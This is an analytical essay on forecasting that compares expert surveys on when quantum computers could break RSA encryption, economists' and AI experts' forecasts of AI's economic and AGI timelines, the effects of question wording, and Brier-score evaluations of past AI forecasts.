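The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risk in finance, has published a survey of quantum experts every year since 2019. The experts estimate how likely it is that someone will build, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*).

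Experts choose from seven ranges: below 1%, 1–5%, 5–30%, 30–70%, 70–95%, 95–99% and above 99%. Mosca and Piani then calculate two averages, a "pessimistic" one using the bottom of each chosen range and an "optimistic" one using the top.

The five-year answers in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) show how this works. Of 40 experts, 27 chose below 1%, nine chose 1–5%, three chose 5–30% and one chose 30–70%. The two averages are

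$$\frac{27(0)+9(1)+3(5)+1(30)}{40}=1.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{27(1)+9(5)+3(30)+1(70)}{40}=5.8\%$$

The gap between them comes entirely from the width of the ranges. It is not a margin of error or a measure of how much the experts disagree.

| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years, optimistic reading | Within 10 years, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 6% | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 11% | Up to 31% |
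| 2024 | 32 | 14% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | | 28–49% |

The last row comes from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026. The pessimistic ten-year figure rose from 19% to 28% in a year, and the 19% appears in the 2024 report's executive summary. Ivezic mistakenly writes that the figure doubled from 14%, which is the optimistic figure for five years.

Some of the rise would have happened even if no expert had changed their mind, because "within ten years" reaches one year further into the future in each survey. In 2024 the pessimistic reading was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, and interpolating between them gives about 23% for eleven. The 2025 figure for roughly the same date was 28%. So the later end date accounts for about four of the nine points, and the other five or so came from new opinions or new respondents.

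The wide ranges can also exaggerate small changes. An expert who moves from 29% to 31% switches ranges, which adds 25 points to their pessimistic score and 40 to their optimistic one. Ivezic worries that two or three such moves could produce a dramatic headline. But with 26 experts, three such moves would add less than five points to the optimistic average. That average rose by 15 points, which would take about ten moves. The increase therefore probably reflects a real change in opinion, a change in who answered, or both.

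The survey began with 22 experts, according to Quantum Computing Report, and reached 47 in the Global Risk Institute's 2021 edition before shrinking to 26. None of the 26 works in China, and they answered before Pinnacle and the latest estimates for elliptic curves came out. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. But they disclose this and publish the answers in enough detail for readers to recalculate the averages.

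The experts disagreed more than the averages suggest. In 2024 five of the 32 put the ten-year chance above 70%, and those five account for about two-thirds of the pessimistic average. The median answer was 5–30%. One expert wrote that the chance was "near-zero" within ten years, while another said the timeline could suddenly shift. By 2025 half of the experts put the chance at about 50% or higher.

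Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020* dates the first survey to November 2019, so its five-year window closed in November 2024, without a code-breaking machine. The 2020 survey's window has also closed, and the 2021 survey's window is closing now. These outcomes are weak evidence of the experts' accuracy. If their answers followed the same pattern as in 2022, nearly all of them expected no such machine so soon, and so did almost everyone else in the field.

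The ten-year answers will be a better test. By Sevilla and Riedel's count, five of the 22 experts in the 2019 survey thought a machine that could break RSA-2048 was likely by 2030, and half thought it likely by 2035. If 2030 passes without one, those five will have been too optimistic.

One forecast about an earlier step, error-corrected memory, has been accurate so far. In 2022 a respondent expected several technologies to demonstrate such memory within five years, but thought large computations would probably take more than ten years. Google and Quantinuum have since demonstrated error-corrected memories, and large computations are not yet possible.

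### Confident predictions and sceptics

People further from the research have made worse forecasts. In December 2019, 73% of 305 senior security professionals expected quantum computers to crack current encryption within five years, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today's Encryption* (2019). This had not happened by December 2024. The same article reported that the consensus among experts was ten years or more, so readers could have known at the time to believe the experts.

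Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in January 2025 that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. Shares in several quantum companies fell by more than a third in a day. In March he told their executives that he had been wrong, and by June he was saying the technology was reaching an inflection point. Nobody can properly judge the accuracy of his original forecast, because "very useful" has no agreed meaning.

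Some people doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that a useful machine would have to control impossibly many continuously varying quantities, since it takes about 10³⁰⁰ of them to describe 1,000 qubits. Supporters reply that engineers have to control only the qubits, not every number in the description, and that error correction turns small continuous errors into a limited set of faults that a computer can detect and fix.

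The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that noise in quantum systems will prevent error correction from working well enough for large computations. The experiments on Willow and Helios count against the strongest version of this view, because adding physical qubits made the logical qubit more reliable, as error-correction theory predicted. But they do not rule out a new source of errors in machines a thousand times as large.

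In the 2024 survey, four of the 32 experts expressed such doubts, putting the chance of a code-breaking machine within 30 years below 70%. One of them never went above 50%, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either build one or discover what was stopping them.

Mattsson (2023), in *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*, offered this bet to a mailing list on encryption standards, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein accepted. Bernstein expects a public announcement that includes the factors, so a secret success by an intelligence agency might not settle the bet. In a 2025 survey, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret work thought it could change the timeline by two years or more.

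Even the word "conservative" can cause confusion. A physicist making a conservative forecast assumes the machine will arrive late, while a security officer assumes it will arrive early because that is safer. This confusion arose over *"The status of quantum computer development"*, a study for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI. In a discussion of the study, Bashiri (2025) had to explain that he and his co-authors believed code-breaking machines would "with high probability" exist within 16 years. Mosca and Piani's "optimistic" reading is likewise bad for anyone with secrets to protect.

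### Combining the methods

Trends and resource estimates are more useful together than separately. The table below starts from 1,200 physical qubits in mid-2026 and shows when the largest machine would reach each target at the fastest and slowest growth rates that Gershteyn and Alber consider.

| Target | Qubits needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, 2019 estimate | 20 million | 2040 | 2061 |
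| RSA-2048, Gidney | 1 million | 2036 | 2050 |
| Elliptic curves, Google and others | 500,000 | 2035 | 2048 |
| RSA-2048, Pinnacle | 100,000 | 2032 | 2042 |

These dates estimate only when quantum computers will have enough qubits. The qubits would also have to be accurate, work together and run without interruption for days or weeks. Gershteyn and Alber allow another 2 to 12 years for this. They also assume that the number of qubits needed will keep falling, halving every 4 to 20 years. With these assumptions, their hardware model centres on about 2052 for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, while the Global Risk Institute's surveys centre on 2038 to 2040.

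Giving the surveys and the hardware model equal weight produces a one-in-six chance by 2035, about 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. The median, 2046, falls between the combined forecast's two peaks, one around 2040 and the other in the 2050s, and neither the surveys nor the hardware model makes that year particularly likely. The chance by 2035 depends heavily on the weights. It falls to 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and rises to 24% if they get three-quarters.

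The hardware model may underestimate the pace of progress. It assumes that the number of physical qubits required will halve every four years at best, although it recently halved every 1.4 years. Some slowdown is likely, because researchers have already found the easiest savings. In its original form, the method behind Gidney's estimate needs about 1,730 logical qubits, so a machine with 100,000 physical qubits would have fewer than 60 for each logical qubit. But another halving within four years would not be surprising, especially now that AI systems are finding new quantum attacks. A chance of 10 to 30% by the end of 2035 seems reasonable, and the upper half of that range is easier to defend than it was before 2025.

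### When to replace encryption

Organisations can decide when to act without knowing the exact date. Mosca's inequality, which Mosca and Piani use in their reports, says that data is at risk if

$$T_{\text{shelf life}} + T_{\text{migration}} > T_{\text{threat}}$$

The shelf life is how long the data must stay secret, the migration time is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and the threat time is how long until an attacker has a suitable machine. Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its systems and must protect patient records for 20. Records it sends in 2031, just before it finishes, must stay secret until 2051. On Gershteyn and Alber's figures, a code-breaking machine will probably exist by then, so the hospital is already late.

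RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) judged that the United States very likely had enough time to prepare if it started immediately. RAND expected new encryption standards within five years but expected the full transition to take decades. The US standards institute NIST issued the first of these standards in 2024.

Governments have set faster schedules. According to Ivezic, Canada wants federal departments to finish moving their high-priority systems by the end of 2031, and the European Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. Gershteyn and Alber put only about a 10% chance on a code-breaking machine before 2032, so organisations that meet these deadlines will probably be in time to protect new messages, though they cannot protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

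## Asking economists, AI experts and forecasters

In the Global Risk Institute's survey, quantum experts estimate when one particular machine will exist. AI's economic effects are harder to survey, because they depend both on how capable AI becomes and on what AI that capable would do to the economy. Two people might both forecast growth of 2.5%, one because she expects AI to stop improving and the other because he expects brilliant AI that hospitals and courts are slow to use. A survey with questions only about growth would not reveal that they disagree about AI.

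Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues asked about the two parts separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026. They published enough detail for readers to check how much the results depend on the method.

### How the survey worked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour, and the people who wrote the best explanations won prizes.

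Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write a novel good enough for a mainstream publisher. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
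- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It can finish years of research in months or days and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional, but nobody has to be using it.

Respondents then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, once overall (the unconditional forecast) and once for each of the three scenarios (the conditional forecasts). For growth, "2050" means the yearly average from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. Everyone gave a middle estimate. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a low figure that they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

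The rapid scenario combines AI advances in research, novel-writing and plumbing, so no scenario fits someone who expects AI to surpass human mathematicians while robots remain clumsy. The written explanations suggest that people who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The probability that AI will outperform scientists by 2030 could therefore be considerably higher than the probability of the rapid scenario.

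### What each group expects

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows the median answers on rapid progress and on growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | Middle half of answers for the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0 to 4.5% |
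| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1 to 10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6 to 5.0% |
| US public | 19% | 2.4% | About 3% | 4.5% | 3.1 to 7.0% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% two decades later, with an 80% range of 1 to 7%. That would still bring the US economy to $54.7 trillion by 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion implied by the overall forecast. In this scenario, the economists also expect only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of that drop in workers to AI.

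According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is high compared with other forecasts. For 2025–29, it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. For 2045–49, it is about one percentage point above the two available alternatives, official forecasts of 1.3% and 1.6%. AI probably explains only part of that gap, because the economists' forecast for slow AI progress, 2.0%, is also above both alternatives.

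The medians also don't reflect the large minority of AI experts who expect faster growth. A quarter of the AI experts expect growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and a quarter expect at least 5.5% overall. Double-digit forecasts are unusual among economists.

### Checking that the answers fit together

If people's forecasts are coherent, their overall forecast should be close to the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. For the economists' growth forecasts for 2050, that average is

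$$0.386 \times 2.0\% + 0.474 \times 2.8\% + 0.140 \times 3.5\% \approx 2.6\%$$

The median economist's direct answer was 2.5%, so the forecasts fit together well.

This check is approximate because medians do not combine the way averages do. A small chance of very fast growth raises someone's average forecast but may leave their median unchanged. The calculation also mixes an average of everyone's probabilities with medians that may come from different economists.

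Karger and colleagues also checked the answers for consistency. If someone's overall forecast was outside the range of their own three scenario forecasts, they asked that person to reconsider, and they dropped the forecast if it stayed outside. Some of the agreement therefore comes from this cleaning, although it barely changed the economists' medians.

The same calculation helps identify which assumption matters most. If growth in the rapid scenario were 30% instead of 3.5%, the weighted average would rise from 2.6% to 6.3%, even if the chance of rapid progress stayed at 14%. Anyone who plans for the average outcome, such as a pension fund, therefore needs to know more than the median.

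### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham concluded from his collection of published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this with the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. They combined the forecasts into one distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points. They then divided its variance (the square of the standard deviation) among its sources. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation that each source would produce alone.

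| Source of variance | Share | Standard deviation by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.33 points |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.60 points |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.2% | 0.34 points |

Most of the variance therefore comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, not from disagreement among economists. A typical economist would be unsure how fast the economy will grow even without AI, because nobody can foresee recessions five years ahead.

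Most of the variance that comes from disagreement reflects different views of what AI would do to the economy. Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1 percentage points, whereas only 0.3 of the 5.2 points in the last row comes from disagreement. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about economics.

But disagreement about AI progress affects these growth forecasts much only if AI has a large effect on growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% increases expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would increase expected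 growth by almost four points.

Karger and colleagues also cap growth at 10% a year when they combine the forecasts, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Two economists may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small.

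So the result is good evidence about academic economists, most of whom expect moderate effects, but weak evidence about why Acemoglu's forecast and Epoch AI's model differ so much. Cunningham compared published forecasts that included such extremes, and he may be right about those.

### How large an effect, and when

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, since mid-2025. In its first round, the panel estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century and level 9 a technology of the millennium. The average expert put the chance that AI reaches level 8 or above at 63%, and level 9 or above at 32%.

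The panel answered again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That adds up to 70% for level 8 or above and 35% for level 9 or above.

Comparing averages from two rounds can be misleading if different people answered, so it is better to compare the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the scale is logarithmic, these increases, taken literally, mean that the experts expect AI to be about 1.6 times as important as they had thought, and the superforecasters about 2.5 times. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

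A 35% chance of level 9 or above is roughly a 35% chance that AI will match the agricultural or industrial revolution by 2040. This seems hard to reconcile with growth forecasts of about 3%. A median forecast can leave out an outcome with a 35% chance, but the panel's high-end forecasts are modest too. In February 2026, the panel's median expert gave only a 10% chance to growth above 6% a year in the late 2040s. Many of these experts must therefore think that AI could be as important as the printing press without making the economy grow very fast. That view is coherent, since growth was also slow during the industrial revolution, but it means that readers cannot convert Richter levels into growth rates.

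The panel also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. By the panel's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

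The experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Interpolating between the panel's dates puts that chance at 50% around 2057, so it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

### Company leaders, independent researchers and an open letter

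People at AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said it might take five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

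Independent researchers disagree about timing. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

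| Who, and when | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
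| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Different definitions explain some of the gap, since "Minimal AGI" is presumably easier to reach than the panel's version. But they can't explain all of it, because Patel expects AI to match the best experts, a higher standard of skill than the panel's, and expects this 20 years earlier.

Timing probably explains more. The panel answered before the most striking mathematical results of 2026, which were the main reason Patel changed his mind. The panel may well give an earlier date next time, especially as AI had almost reached the panel's end-of-2026 estimate on one software benchmark before the survey closed. However, company leaders who make public predictions may not be typical of their staff.

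Company leaders also expect larger effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. This is one of the few disagreements between the two sides that official statistics will settle soon.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, they wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, governments and technology leaders to prepare.

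Economists could sign the statement without abandoning the cautious forecasts they had given a few months earlier, because it is worded in terms of what "may" and "could" happen. Even an economist who gave rapid progress a 14% chance could sign without changing that estimate. Acemoglu signed, and so did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that prominent economists take a transformation seriously enough to prepare for it, but it cannot replace a survey. It includes no probabilities, and the 200 people who chose to sign are not a representative sample of the profession.

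### How wording changes the answer

The largest known wording effect comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about two milestones. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

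| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so AI that could do every task could do every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both definitions are about what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of abilities such as reasoning, while "any occupation" makes them picture a robot surgeon or nursery teacher.

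Reports that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 leave out another answer from the same survey that is almost seven decades later. The dates by which the researchers see a 10% chance are only ten years apart, so those dates are a safer guide for anyone who mainly needs to know how soon to prepare.

Both dates also moved in a single year, by 13 years for the first milestone and 48 for the second. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some of the change was probably a response to real progress. But an estimate that can move by 48 years within a year is not precise. The responses are now three years old, and they are better evidence about how wording affects answers than about AI.

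The form of the question can also affect the forecast. A researcher can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, or for the chance that it is reached by a particular year, such as 2043. Consistent answers to the two would lie on the same probability curve, but actual answers may not. Grace and colleagues used both forms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the framing of a question can change the results substantially. The best protection is to assign wordings to respondents at random and publish the results for each. If results are available for only one wording, readers should widen the range around the forecast.

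### When researchers misread their own question

In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average member of its expert panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Two readers noticed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress.

A worked example makes the difference clearer. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the percentage is

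$$0.10 \times 80\% + 0.90 \times 15\% = 21.5\%$$

She would answer about 22%, and a careless reader would conclude that she thought rapid progress twice as likely as she did. At least one respondent later said that he had also misread the question, so it is unclear what the 23% means.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. It had a sensible reason for asking an indirect question. "Rapid progress" has no official measure, and a vote among experts gives researchers a result against which to score forecasts. Karger and colleagues improved the question in their survey by asking for the *probability* that "rapid" would be the most common choice in a panel of experts. This is closer to what readers want to know, but it still includes a guess about how others will vote. A survey could avoid this by asking separately for the respondent's own probability of rapid progress and a forecast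 of the vote.

### Numbers on the screen and people who decline

People who are unsure of an answer tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Karger and colleagues showed respondents a chart of past US growth beside the question about future growth. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and the median economist forecast 2.5%. Karger and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be one reason their respondents expected less growth than some people in the AI industry do.

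Respondents also saw the expert panel's earlier averages for the three scenarios, which were about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists' own average for moderate progress was almost the same, at 47%, but they gave rapid progress only 14%, so they did not simply copy the panel's averages.

Past growth is useful information, and without it many members of the public would have to guess what growth rate is normal. But no group in the survey answered without seeing the chart of past growth, so nobody can tell how much it influenced the forecasts. A survey could easily test this by leaving out the chart for a random half of the respondents.

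A more serious problem is that very few of the experts Karger and colleagues invited took part. They contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample includes 121, about 2.5%. By contrast, 38 of 54 superforecasters completed the survey. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

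To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of economists who were less likely to answer. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of those invited but only 26% of those who answered. If experience were the only adjustment, each of them would count as about 2.2 respondents (57/26). Economists with ten years or less made up 15% of those invited and 31% of those who answered, so each would count as about half a respondent. They also adjusted for continent, and the largest final weight was 13 times the smallest.

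Reweighting lowered the economists' 2050 growth forecast for the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. It also lowered their forecast of the share of adults in the workforce from 58% to 55%, which made that forecast less cautious. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers can observe. If economists who find AI exciting are more willing to spend eight hours on a survey about it, weighting by age or continent will not remove the bias. The researchers did not reweight the other groups' answers.

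AI researchers may have a similar bias, since people who choose a field are often optimistic about it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias from who answered less likely, but it doesn't rule out bias from who becomes an AI researcher.

A second sample recruited differently is a better test than any adjustment. The expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in Karger and colleagues' sample, but expected growth of 4.0% in the late 2040s if it happened, close to the 3.5% in that sample. The probability economists give to rapid progress therefore depends a lot on who answers and when, while their views of its effects are fairly stable.

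The economists' average probability of rapid progress is unstable, but that matters less for their growth forecast. Doubling it from 14% to 28%, at the expense of slow progress, would raise their weighted growth forecast for 2050 only from 2.6% to 2.8%. A forecaster who wants to use the survey should spend more time deciding whether to believe the 3.5% growth the economists expect if progress is rapid.

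## Scoring past forecasts about AI

Nobody can yet check economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, but many forecasts that economists, AI researchers and superforecasters made about exam results, software benchmarks and company revenue have come due. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

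### How to score a probability

A forecast of 8.6% isn't simply wrong when the event happens, because about one in twelve such events should happen. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the Olympiad, the scores are

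$$(0.023-1)^2 = 0.955 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.086-1)^2 = 0.835$$

Both scores are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, so the superforecasters' extra confidence would have improved their score by less than 0.01. Because an AI did win gold, that confidence worsened their score by 0.12.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, chose the Brier score for their forecasting prizes because it is "proper", meaning that people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

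$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports 10% has an expected score of 0.09. Reporting 0% or 20% would raise it to 0.10. The incentive to report honestly can fail if only the top few forecasters win large prizes, because an extreme answer then gives a better chance of winning.

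### Why one surprise proves little

If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events, and every probability is exactly right, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the events happens. A critic who looked only at one that happened would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was hopeless.

More surprises are stronger evidence only if they have separate causes. The Olympiad question came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also included questions about three AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results.

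| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | New problems that require proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.82 | 0.58 |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But one cause, language models improving faster than expected, could easily produce all four. If the least likely result never happened without the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of that result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

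Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent questions a correlated set is worth. If there are *n* questions and the typical correlation between them is *ρ*, then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3 independent questions. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but with any plausible correlation, these four surprises count as far fewer than four independent ones. They are good evidence that both groups underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, but only modest evidence that the experts understood it better.

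### The rest of the 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people, who spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

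Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. So a general bias against new technology can't explain why they were too cautious about AI.

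Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

Trend extrapolation also did well at predicting AI's forecasting ability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended a trend line on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. AI had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

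### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people about how much AI would progress over the coming year. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025. The last column shows the expected rise divided by the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the forecasters underestimated the rise.

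| Measure | Start | Forecast | Actual | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
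| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

The record on mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The error on SWE-bench looks worse when measured from o3's score of 71.7%, because forecasters expected almost twice the rise that occurred from there.

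Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the cybersecurity miss. Some people based their forecasts on how hard the test sounded instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models were good at hacking.

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because of a mistake in the question. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the mistake explains at most 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

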